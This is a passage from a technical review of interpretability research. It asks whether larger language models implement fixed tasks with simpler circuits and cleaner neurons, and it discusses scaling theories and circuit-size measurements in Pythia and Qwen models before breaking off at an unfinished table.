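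Several replies followed within months. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the correction for choosing the best layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so convergence in overall structure remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in how much of the structure they cover. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic worry that some of the measured alignment may be spurious correlation. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

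*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), the most relevant reply for mechanisms, studies language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their representations were most alike in the layers that process the input and less alike where the models turn it into a decision. Untrained models had a centered kernel alignment (CKA) of 0.864 with each other and trained models 0.612, so training made the models less alike on this measure.

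Even complete convergence would provide little evidence about how complex the models' mechanisms are. Two strong models could represent the same cities as similar and still use many components to name a capital. The hypothesis supports the claim that stronger models have simpler mechanisms mainly because it assumes a simplicity bias, which similarity scores don't test directly.

### Natural abstractions

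The alignment researcher John Wentworth, who wrote *The Plan − 2024 Update*, predicts convergence for a different reason. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world's structure favours certain concepts, so capable learners with very different designs should arrive at roughly the same ones.

A coin with an unknown bias is a simple example. Once we know the bias, the outcome of one flip tells us nothing more about the others. We can also estimate the bias from any large sample of the flips, so no particular flip is essential. Wentworth calls a variable with both properties a natural latent. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two halves of the data and $\Lambda$ is the latent, the conditions are roughly

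$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

Suppose another learner has its own natural latent, $\Lambda'$, which it can work out from either half of the data. Once we know $\Lambda$, the halves are independent, so the two values of $\Lambda'$ worked out from them are independent too. They can always agree only if neither varies. So $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$, and by the same argument $\Lambda'$ determines $\Lambda$. The two learners therefore have the same concept, though they may represent it differently. Real data meet these conditions only approximately, so the match is approximate too.

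A concept of this kind also reduces the number of links a learner needs. A learner that tracked how each of a thousand flips bears on every other would need 499,500 links, one per pair, while a learner with a concept of bias needs only a thousand, one per flip. Olah's explanation requires this kind of reduction.

But learners can share a concept and still compute it differently. A fish's fin and a dolphin's flipper do similar jobs with different arrangements of bone and muscle. Some human concepts may also not be natural in Wentworth's sense. "Contamination", for example, depends on what people consider bad, so the structure of the physical world is probably not enough to define it. The hypothesis makes simpler mechanisms plausible for some tasks, but it doesn't predict how many parts a trained transformer will use.

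### Larger models may add ever rarer skills

A model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, but particular abilities often appear suddenly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that models learn in indivisible units called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or an algorithm, and a model either has it or doesn't.

If training picks up the most useful quanta first, larger models differ from smaller ones by adding rarer quanta. The researchers assume that the $k$-th quantum is useful with a frequency of

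$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}.$$

A model with the first $n$ quanta still makes avoidable errors wherever it needs a later one. Adding up the frequencies of all the later quanta gives an avoidable loss proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If each quantum takes up $C$ parameters, a model with $N$ parameters holds about $N/C$ of them, so

$$L(N) - L_\infty \propto N^{-\alpha}.$$

The researchers measured $\alpha \approx 0.083$ on six models from Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text. With that exponent, halving the avoidable loss takes $2^{1/0.083}$, or about 4,200, times as many quanta, so a stronger model is much more complex in total. Per-task complexity stays the same, but only because the theory gives every quantum the same complexity $C$ at every scale.

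Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that had to learn 500 parity tasks, some much more common than others. Larger networks learned more of the tasks, roughly in order of frequency, and typically failed a given task below some size and solved it above that size. The total loss fell smoothly because it averaged over many sudden improvements. For language, they grouped 10,000 predictions of the smallest Pythia model by which parameters they depended on. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. They estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but isn't a strict test of it.

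For most language predictions, loss improved at several model sizes instead of in a single jump, which Michaud and colleagues interpret as many quanta contributing to one prediction. If scaling only adds quanta, a large model would use more of them than a small one on the same prompt, so its per-task complexity would rise. They acknowledge that scaling might change what a network learns instead of just adding to it. A strong model could have simpler mechanisms only if something like this happens, with new quanta replacing old ones or each quantum becoming simpler.

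Researchers still use the quantization model, but it has known weaknesses. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises it for treating skills as independent when some may build on others, and notes that the quanta that researchers find often don't match any skill people can recognise. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model predicts well how loss falls as the number of parameters grows, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps.

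Other work has relaxed its assumptions. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lets tasks differ in the resources they take to learn, to explain why an architecture that can express more may improve faster with scale. If a better architecture lets a model learn some skills with fewer resources, a larger model might too, though that is a further inference. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines parameters and data in one law. Training on the same text again doesn't expose a model to new rare skills, so a large model with little text may learn hardly any more skills than a smaller one.

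### Superposition does not disappear with scale

A larger model might not need to add features if the smaller one already had them in superposition. Liu, Liu and Gore studied this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), using a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model in which some features are more common than others. They could make the model store few features or many by changing how strongly training shrinks or enlarges the weights.

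In weak superposition, the model represents only the most common features, and its loss comes from the features it leaves out. A wider model does better because it represents more of them. This is essentially the quantization model. In strong superposition, every feature has a direction, and the loss comes from interference between features. A wider model has the same features, but their directions are further apart.

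The interference follows from geometry. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is zero at a right angle. If we fit $\nu$ directions into $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least

$$\kappa = \sqrt{\frac{\nu - m}{m(\nu - 1)}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \quad \text{when } \nu \gg m.$$

Interference between two features depends on the square of their overlap, so it falls roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of dimensions. On this approximation, typical overlaps are about 0.036 in GPT-2 Small and 0.009 in GPT-3. GPT-3 has sixteen times as many dimensions, so the interference would be about sixteen times smaller.

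Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured how much the tokens' vectors overlap in the matrix that turns the model's last vector into predictions. The average squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as $m^{-0.91}$, close to the predicted $m^{-1}$. They conclude that all these models, including the largest, are in strong superposition.

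So superposition seems to persist as models grow, but the overlapping features interfere with each other less. This could make a large model's features easier to separate without making its mechanisms any simpler. The evidence also covers only tokens, whose number is fixed for a given vocabulary, and the toy model omits the layers that do most of the computing. A larger language model may well have more abstract features to store than a smaller one, even if both use the same 50,000 tokens.

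### Measuring the complexity of a whole model

In 2020, Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer measured how much of a trained model has to change for it to learn a new task. Normally, fine-tuning can adjust every parameter. They allowed changes only within a random subspace,

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the trained model, $P$ a fixed random matrix and $z$ a short list of adjustable numbers. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest length of $z$ that achieves, for example, 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning. In one case, 200 numbers were enough for RoBERTa, a model with 335 million parameters. Larger models also tended to need fewer numbers.

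The intrinsic dimension describes the change that makes a model do a task, but the mechanism also includes everything in the model that the change uses. A simple change can set off a complex computation, so this result doesn't establish that stronger models are simpler per task. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) point out in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that it is unclear how the intrinsic dimension relates to the effective dimension of the original model.

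Urdshals and colleagues themselves used the learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the parameters must be set. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the trained model's. For small $\epsilon$, and ignoring a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. Each time we halve the error $\epsilon$ that we tolerate, we need about $\lambda$ more bits to specify the parameters. In a model with two parameters and a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the acceptable settings form a disc whose area is proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$, the second parameter can take any value, and $\lambda = 1/2$. Memorising the data presumably requires a network to set many parameters precisely, while learning a general rule may leave most of them free.

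For a model with $d$ parameters, the theory predicts that an adequate copy needs about $(\lambda/d)\log_2(1/\epsilon)$ bits per parameter. To test this, the researchers took Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters at many points during training and rounded their parameters more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Over large stretches of training, the number of distinct values needed per parameter rose linearly with the estimated coefficient $\lambda$ ($R^2$ of 0.98 or more).

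Both numbers generally rose during training, so a model of fixed size becomes harder to compress as it learns. This suggests that its total complexity grows with its capability. We can't tell from these results whether a larger model is more complex than a smaller one, because the estimates depend on settings that the researchers had to vary with size, and they were in the hundreds for models with anywhere from millions to billions of parameters. For reasons like these, Urdshals and colleagues focus on comparisons within one model.

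The coefficient can also describe a single part of a model. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) measured it for each attention head in a small two-layer transformer. In the second layer, heads with low values followed simple procedures, such as matching brackets or continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Heads with high values had memorised many common word combinations. The method can also restrict the measurement to one kind of text, such as computer code, which brings it closer to per-task complexity. The paper did not compare this transformer with a larger one.

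Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia models of different sizes in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*. They took each model at the point in training where it had seen about 20 tokens per parameter, and estimated how much information had passed from the text into the model.

Imagine sending the training text to someone who has an identical untrained model. We encode each token using the model's current predictions, and then both copies train on it. The message is long at first and gets shorter per token as the predictions improve. Its total length is the sum of the losses during training. If the receiver had the finished model from the start, the message would need only the final loss for every token. The difference is roughly an upper limit on the information $K$ in the finished model:

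$$K \log 2 \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{D} \left(\text{loss on token } k \text{ during training} - \text{final loss on token } k\right).$$

This limit grew as about $6 \times 10^5 \cdot N^{0.5}$ bits, where $N$ is the number of parameters and the exponent has an uncertainty of 0.1. A model with 100 times as many parameters would have about ten times as much information in total but about a tenth as much per parameter. By this estimate, total complexity rises much more slowly than the number of parameters.

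The fit gives an upper limit of about 72 bits per parameter for a model with 70 million parameters, and 7 for one with 7 billion. Storing the models at 4 bits per parameter takes less, so the limit is too loose to show how much information these models contain. It should fall below 4 bits only at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. The researchers also tried a model with 12 billion parameters but dropped it because the compression failed. Some independent evidence supports the downward trend, since larger models lose less accuracy when compressed to the same number of bits per parameter.

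Finzi and colleagues use these quantities to calculate an upper limit on how much worse a model can do on new tokens than on its training text. The largest term in this limit is the model's information per training token multiplied by the loss from random guessing. In a typical case, they estimate a total gap of at most 1.8 nats per token, compared with a training loss of about 2 nats per token and a loss of 11 from guessing. If the model's information grows more slowly than its training data, this limit becomes tighter with scale. The larger model would then be simpler relative to its training data, though still more complex in total.

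### More skills, each possibly cheaper

The two sets of theories are compatible, because a model can gain skills faster than it gains complexity. Suppose the number of quanta, or skills, grows in proportion to the parameters, as Michaud and colleagues assume, and the information grows with their square root, as Finzi and colleagues' estimate suggests. A model 100 times larger would then have 100 times as many skills but only ten times as much information, so each skill would need a tenth as many bits on average. Shared concepts, such as one cheese feature used for ten languages, could produce this reduction.

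This calculation is speculative, because one of its inputs is an assumption and the other is a loose upper limit. The average can also fall without any old skill becoming simpler. Suppose a small model has 100 skills that take 10 units each, and a large model has 10,000 skills that take 10,000 units in total, an average of 1 each. The original 100 skills might now take 1 unit each, as the hypothesis suggests, or they might still take 10 if the 9,900 new skills are rare facts that take about 0.9 each. Measuring the whole model can't distinguish these cases, because the total is the same in both.

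## Do the circuits for a fixed task shrink as models grow?

Circuits offer a more direct test than measurements of whole models. If stronger models have simpler mechanisms, a large model should have a smaller circuit than a small one for a task that both can do. Several studies allow this comparison in ordinary language models, mostly in the Pythia family. A circuit usually takes up a smaller share of a larger model, but there is little sign that it gets smaller in absolute terms. The result depends heavily on how researchers look for the circuit.

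### Ways to measure a circuit

The simplest measure of a circuit's size is its number of components, usually attention heads and MLPs. A finer measure is its number of edges, the routes by which one component's output reaches a later component. The two measures can rank circuits differently. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that if two circuits have the same number of edges, the one with more components may be easier to understand, because each component has fewer relationships to work out. It still favours circuits with few components, since these should interact less with the circuits for other tasks.

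Papers often report the fraction of a model's edges that the circuit keeps. This shows how much of the model the search has ruled out, but it is a poor measure of the circuit's complexity. Each component can pass information to almost every later one, so doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of edges. A circuit that stayed exactly the same would therefore make up a smaller fraction of a larger model's edges.

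We can also ask how much information it takes to say which edges are in the circuit. If a model has $E$ edges and the circuit keeps $k$ of them, picking out the right set takes

$$\log_2 \binom{E}{k} \text{ bits.}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has 1,000 edges and its circuit keeps 300. Specifying which ones takes about 880 bits. A large model has 50,000 edges and its circuit keeps 1,400, which takes about 9,200 bits to specify. The fraction kept has fallen elevenfold, from 30 to 2.8 per cent, but the description has grown tenfold. Some of that growth comes only from the graph being bigger, because picking 300 edges out of 50,000 would take about 2,600 bits. The formula also leaves out what the edges carry, so it is best read alongside the number of edges.

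A last measure is the number of heads that researchers must ablate to destroy 80 per cent of the model's performance on the task. This reflects how concentrated a mechanism is, rather than how large. A chain of 40 essential heads scores 1, because removing any one of them breaks it, while ten heads that each contribute a tenth of the answer score 8.

### Larger Pythia models use the same steps but more components

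In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject or completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. For each model, they estimated how much every edge mattered and searched for the smallest circuit that reached 80 per cent of the full model's performance.

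Tigges and colleagues studied one task, indirect object identification, in more detail. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, and others use this to direct attention away from "John". Finally, some heads copy "Mary" and others lower the score of the repeated name. They found these steps in every model from 160 million parameters upwards, with small differences. For example, the 160-million-parameter model lacked one type of head that the larger models used to detect the repetition.

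The larger models nevertheless had larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the number of components in its circuit was 0.6 for the task about pronouns, 0.72 for both the indirect-object and verb tasks, and 0.9 for the task about years. Much the same three steps can describe how the small and the large model handle indirect objects, but the large model uses more components to carry them out.

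These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Pythia has only six models in this range, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual test of significance, and only the result for years would pass. The component counts are also averaged over all of training, including the early part when a model can't yet do the task, and the researchers warn that circuits from that part are generally not meaningful. The results are some evidence against shrinking circuits, but they don't rule them out.

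### Copying a sequence in five models

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give exact edge counts for five Pythia models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Their main task was copying, in which a model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, and should predict the target. They found circuits with ACDC, an algorithm that tests the edges one at a time. It replaces the value an edge carries with the value from a prompt without the repetition, and removes the edge if this changes the model's output by less than a chosen threshold.

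They wanted to know whether models use different circuits for rare and common words, so they extracted 75 circuits, 15 from each model. The averages also let us compare models of different sizes. The bits in the table below are calculated with the formula above. Divergence measures how far the circuit's predictions are from the full model's, and is zero when they are identical.

| Pythia model | Edges in the model | Edges in the circuit | Share kept | Bits | Divergence |
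|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 409 | 30.9% | 1,200 | 0.25 |
| 160M | 11,467 | 1,407 | 12.3% | 6,200 | 0.29 |
| 410M | 80,581 | 3,581 | 4.4% | 21,100 | 0.32 |
| 1B | 10,009 | 915 | 9.1% | 4,400 | 0.52 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2,277 | 2.8% | 14,900 | 0.56 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the circuit's share of the model's edges falls elevenfold, but the number of edges in the circuit rises more than fivefold and the number of bits almost thirteenfold. The 1-billion-parameter model doesn't fit this pattern because it has only 16 layers with 8 heads each, while the 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers with 16 heads each. The smallest model should probably not count, since it answers only about half of the prompts correctly. The other four show no steady trend.

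The most interesting comparison is between the models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, because they have the same number of layers and heads, and therefore the same number of edges, but the larger one has vectors twice as long. The larger model's circuit is 36 per cent smaller, as the hypothesis predicts, but it keeps only about 90 per cent of its full model's accuracy, while the smaller model's circuit keeps 97.5 per cent. The researchers chose a separate threshold for each model, and the one for the larger model was 2.5 times as high, so ACDC could remove more edges from it.

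Makou and colleagues also repeated the search at neighbouring thresholds for one type of prompt, which gives a count for all five models at the same threshold. From the smallest model to the largest, the circuits kept 590, 1,396, 2,073, 1,425 and 2,097 edges. The two models with identical graphs now differ by about 1 per cent, and the models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters, whose graphs are similar in size, differ by about 2 per cent. So circuit size seems to follow the number of layers and heads, and a three- to sixfold increase in parameters otherwise hardly affects it.

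There is only one circuit per model at this threshold, and equal thresholds don't guarantee equal faithfulness. But a second method gives a similar result. When the researchers ranked edges by estimated importance instead, they needed about 10,700 edges to recover half of the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy, roughly three times as many as ACDC had kept. For the largest model they needed about 11,400, roughly five times as many as ACDC had kept, so the large model's apparent advantage disappears here too.

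On a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", the circuits grew with each increase in model size: 30, 99, 133, 151 and 386 edges. The first and last numbers exaggerate the trend, because the smallest model had the loosest threshold and the largest had the strictest. Among the middle three, which shared a threshold, the circuit in the 1-billion-parameter model had about 50% more edges than the one in the 160-million-parameter model, even though the larger model's full graph is slightly smaller.

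If Olah is right that models handle important patterns cleanly and less important ones messily, rare words might need larger circuits than common ones, and the difference should shrink in stronger models. In the copying task, the difference grew. Circuits for the rarest group of words were 9 per cent larger than those for the most common group in the model with 160 million parameters, and 27 per cent larger in the one with 1.4 billion. But the difference was not statistically significant in either model, and the verb task didn't show the same pattern.

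These tasks may be too easy to test the hypothesis. All the models with at least 160 million parameters copy correctly at least 93 per cent of the time, and there is a simple mechanism for copying. One head marks each word with the word that came before it. A later induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what followed. Makou and colleagues found heads of both kinds at the core of the circuits. If a small model has already learned this mechanism, it doesn't rely on a mix of separate cues that a larger model could replace with something simpler. Slightly harder tasks, which the small model mostly gets right but for the wrong reasons, would be more informative.

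### How many heads does it take to break a task?

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that a model's design matters more than its size. He compared three Pythia models with three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and counted how many attention heads he had to ablate, starting with the most important, to cause 80 per cent damage. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, copying by induction, and recalling facts, such as completing "The capital of France is". He tested recall on the facts that each model knew, and on a smaller set that every model in the family knew.

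| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Induction | can't do it | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts each model knows | 135 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Facts all models in the family know | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Induction became slightly more spread out in both families, from 22 to 28 heads in Pythia and from 2 to 6 in Qwen. On the 84 facts that all three Pythia models know, the number of heads falls from 135 to 50 and then rises to 93. Only this row holds the task fixed. The number falls from 135 to 4 when each model is tested on all the facts it knows, but those sets differ, with 91 facts for the smallest model and 357 for the largest. The smallest model has 144 heads, so a score of 135 means that Venkatesh had to remove nearly all of them. That could mean that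 the model combines many weak cues, or that it relies mostly on its MLPs and no small group of heads matters much.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports much smaller induction circuits, with 3 to 11 heads in models of 124 million to 1 billion parameters. It finds 11 heads in the 410-million-parameter Pythia and only 3 in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. But Makou and colleagues found 25 heads with the standard induction pattern in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, close to Venkatesh's 22. A few heads may be enough to perform induction, even though stopping it may require removing many more.

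Venkatesh attributes the gap between the families to grouped query attention. In Pythia, every head has its own keys, which help determine where it takes information from, and its own values, which determine what it takes. In these Qwen models, groups of six or seven heads share one set of keys and values. Ablating a shared set disrupts every head in the group, so a single ablation has a far larger effect in Qwen than in Pythia. This could explain part of the gap even if the mechanism itself is no simpler.

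The two families also differ in training data, tokenization and the rest of their training recipe. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says that isolating the effect of grouped query attention would require matched models trained with and without it. He also used different factual recall prompts for the two families, with a sentence to continue for Pythia and a question to answer for Qwen.

A bigger problem is that in the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both indirect objects and facts is in the first layer. Everything later in the model depends on what the first layer adds to the residual stream, so ablating a shared head there may break the model in general rather than disable a circuit for these tasks. Venkatesh found that ablating heads in other layers did no such damage, which shows that the first layer is different but not that its role is specific to these tasks. Checking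 whether the ablated model can still predict ordinary text would be more informative.

One result does point to more specific damage. After the ablation, the two smaller Qwen models preferred the wrong name in the indirect object task, whereas a completely broken model might show no preference. But the wrong name appears twice in the prompt, so a damaged model might favour it anyway.

The paper is also inconsistent about the smallest Qwen model. Venkatesh writes in one place that all three models lose their facts after exactly one ablation, and in another that the smallest needs eight. The table lists one for that model. The discrepancy affects the claim that there is a sudden transition between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, after which factual recall collapses to a single bottleneck. This is the sharpest drop with scale in the Qwen results if the smallest model needs eight ablations, but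 if it needs only one, the bottleneck just moves from the fifth layer to the first. It is also unclear whether the damage in the first layer comes from one shared head or from ablating the whole layer.

Venkatesh's data support the conclusion that a model with more parameters isn't necessarily harder to break with a few ablations, but they don't show that larger models have smaller circuits.

### Much larger models

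There is less evidence from models with tens of billions of parameters. An early study, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023), examined how the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. According to Venkatesh's summary, the standard techniques worked on a model of that size, but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found were doing. The study didn't settle whether the circuits were simpler than those in a small model.

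*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) covers models from GPT-2 Small to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It reports circuits of 49 to 347 nodes for modular arithmetic, but its method leaves out the circuits formed by attention heads. Only attention can bring the two numbers together at one token, so these counts describe at most part of the mechanism.

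### Many circuits fit one behaviour

Comparing the size of "the circuit" in two models assumes that each has only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to check every possibility. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed whether its two inputs differ. They found many subnetworks that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of what the neurons in each subnetwork were computing.

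Makou and colleagues found something similar in language models. They ran ACDC three times on the same kind of words, with new examples each time. In the smallest model, 68 to 73 per cent of the edges recurred in all three circuits, compared with 21 to 27 per cent in the largest. Yet each circuit worked about equally well on the others' test prompts. Many edges in the larger model seem to be interchangeable, with chance differences between runs determining which ones ACDC keeps.

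Comparing the smallest faithful circuit in each model would avoid the problem in principle. But nobody can check every subset of 80,581 edges, and an algorithm that removes edges one at a time can easily miss the smallest circuit. If larger models contain more alternative circuits, the one the algorithm finds might exceed the smallest by more.

The smallest circuit may also be the wrong thing to measure. A model that uses two parallel routes to an answer, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does for the capital of Texas, might still give the right answer with only one of them. The smallest circuit would then leave out the other route. This omission matters because the hypothesis is that stronger models can do without the surplus cues that weaker models use.

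The score also depends on which edges researchers keep when they test a circuit. The strict test keeps only the selected edges, while a common, looser test keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. Makou and colleagues tried both on the edges that recurred for every type of word. The 1.4-billion-parameter model answered about 12 per cent of prompts correctly under the strict test and about 97 per cent under the loose one. In the smallest model, the difference was 22 percentage points. Researchers who use the loose test could therefore accept a much smaller set of selected edges in a large model and conclude that large models have simpler circuits.

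### Backup components

Ablation can also mislead because the rest of the model may compensate for the damage. For example, when researchers remove the heads that copy "Mary" in GPT-2 Small, other heads, called backups, do some of the copying instead. McGrath and colleagues found a similar response in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and called it the Hydra effect.

Backups are hard to find by ablating one head at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 Small by the damage that removing each one caused. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure rose to 94 per cent when the researchers first removed the three main copying heads, then ranked the remaining heads by how much more damage removing each one now caused.

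Redundancy can increase the number of heads that must be ablated to destroy a behaviour without increasing the size of the circuit. If any one of ten heads is enough for some step, ACDC can remove nine of them and leave one in the circuit, but destroying the behaviour requires ablating all ten. A larger model with more redundancy could therefore have the same circuit size as a smaller one but require ablating many more heads. In the copying task, however, Makou and colleagues' models gave almost no correct answers when the circuit was removed and everything else was kept, so any backups outside the circuit could not do the whole job.

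A model can compensate for a removed component without having a backup for it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair in the indirect object task comes from components that were already lowering the answer's score. In an invented example, the main heads raise the score of "Mary" by 8, other components raise it by 2, and an opposing component subtracts half of whatever the main heads add. The total is 8 + 2 − 4 = 6. Without the main heads, the opposing component subtracts nothing and the total is 2. The score drops by 4 instead of 8, even though no component has taken over the main heads' work.

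These responses may be stronger in some models than in others, which would distort a comparison more than if they were equally strong. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed half of the eligible attention heads in models of different sizes and measured how much the remaining components compensated. Larger models compensated less when the removed heads included many of those that retrieve information from the prompt, but there was no clear trend when the heads were chosen at random. The removal may also have taken out some of the components that would have compensated. Still, this result means we can't assume that larger models have more backups. A task could take fewer ablations to break in a large model because the model repairs itself less, even if its mechanism is just as complicated as a smaller model's.

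### Does a circuit describe its task?

The complexity of a task's circuit is only meaningful if the circuit is particular to that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks including addition, indirect objects and science questions. They examined whether each circuit is consistent (the same parts recur across prompts) and specific (removing it hurts its own task more than others).

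For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the researchers took the 10 per cent of components that seemed most important as the circuit. The circuits for a task were consistent across prompts. In a typical case, 89 per cent of a prompt's circuit consisted of components that appeared in at least half of the task's circuits. But when circuits were found by this same method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Most of the components, especially the MLPs, were ones that any task would need. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, MLPs are about 4 per cent of the components but made up as much as 41 per cent of a circuit.

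Circuits made of individual neurons had the opposite problem. Removing one of these circuits hurt its own task far more than other tasks, but only about 4 per cent of the neurons in a prompt's circuit came from the set that recurred in at least half of the prompts. The choice of method affected which circuit was found more than the choice of task did. Circuits that two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (1 means identical), while circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

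This makes the results from Tigges and colleagues, who counted heads and MLPs, harder to interpret. If a larger model's circuit has more components, every task might use the extra ones, so the mechanism for years or pronouns hasn't necessarily become more complex. Excluding components that unrelated tasks also use would help, but it could remove some that the task needs.

Li and Subramani fixed the percentage of components in their circuits in advance, so the circuits can't show how size changes with scale. Ten per cent is 23 components in the smallest model they studied and 119 in the largest, whatever the task requires. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) shows why it is better to let the size vary. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, some fixed-size circuits for spelling could also solve arithmetic problems reasonably well. When the researchers instead used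 the smallest circuit that reached 85 per cent faithfulness, the spelling circuits did worse at arithmetic and the tasks separated more clearly. The fixed-size circuits had probably included edges that spelling didn't need.

Li and Subramani also followed a single 1-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2-1B, through training and measured how much its circuits for different prompts overlapped. The overlap was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined over the rest of training. We might expect overlap to increase instead if models replaced many cues with one general mechanism as they improved. However, the model's accuracy was around chance for most of training, so many of these circuits probably didn't correspond to a skill it had.

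## Do neurons and features become cleaner with scale?

Counting a circuit's components leaves out how much each component does. Two circuits with ten neurons each are the same size, but if each neuron in one responds to a single concept and each neuron in the other responds to five, the first is much easier to describe. So a stronger model could have simpler mechanisms even if its circuits have as many components as a weaker model's. Olah's explanation of the valley also concerns individual components, because he attributes it to concepts that don't quite match anything real.

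A small but important group of neurons seems to get cleaner as models grow, but the typical neuron doesn't and may even get messier.

### Neurons that recur across models

Nobody has a list of the right concepts to compare a model's neurons with. One substitute is to check whether a separately trained model has a neuron that behaves the same way. Two models that approximate a concept with odd cues will probably use different cues, but if both have learned the concept itself, they may each have a neuron for it. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared neurons across GPT-2 models that differed only in their random initialization, on the hypothesis that the neurons they shared were more likely to be monosemantic.

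*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to models with different designs and training data. It covered language models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and vision models with up to 5 billion.

They ran two models of similar size on the same 10 million or so tokens of text and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at each position. They then computed the Pearson correlation between each neuron $u$ in one model and each neuron $v$ in the other:

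$$\text{sim}(u,v) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{u_t - \mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{v_t - \mu_v}{\sigma_v}.$$

Here $u_t$ is the activation at position $t$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each neuron's mean and standard deviation. The result is 1 if the two neurons rise and fall together and about 0 if they are unrelated. A pair counts as a match only if each neuron is the other's best match. For example, suppose a Pythia neuron for JavaScript code correlates most strongly with a certain OPT neuron, at 0.8. If another Pythia neuron correlates with that OPT neuron at 0.9, the first pair doesn't count. The researchers call the neurons that pass this test Rosetta Neurons.

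The number of recurring neurons $R$ followed a power law in the total number of neurons $N$:

$$R = cN^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7.$$

The language models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million, a fiftyfold increase. With an exponent of 0.6, the number of recurring neurons grows by a factor of $50^{0.6}$, or about ten, so their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of what it was. The vision models had exponents in the same range.

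The test doesn't require a minimum correlation, so some neurons will match by chance. But untrained networks had few matches, and the number didn't rise steadily with size. Scrambling the text positions in one model of each pair left only 20 to 100 matches.

Larger models usually train on more data, so Dravid and colleagues also compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. All of these models were trained on 300 billion tokens. The last column gives shares calculated from the counts.

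| Parameters | Neurons | Recurring neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
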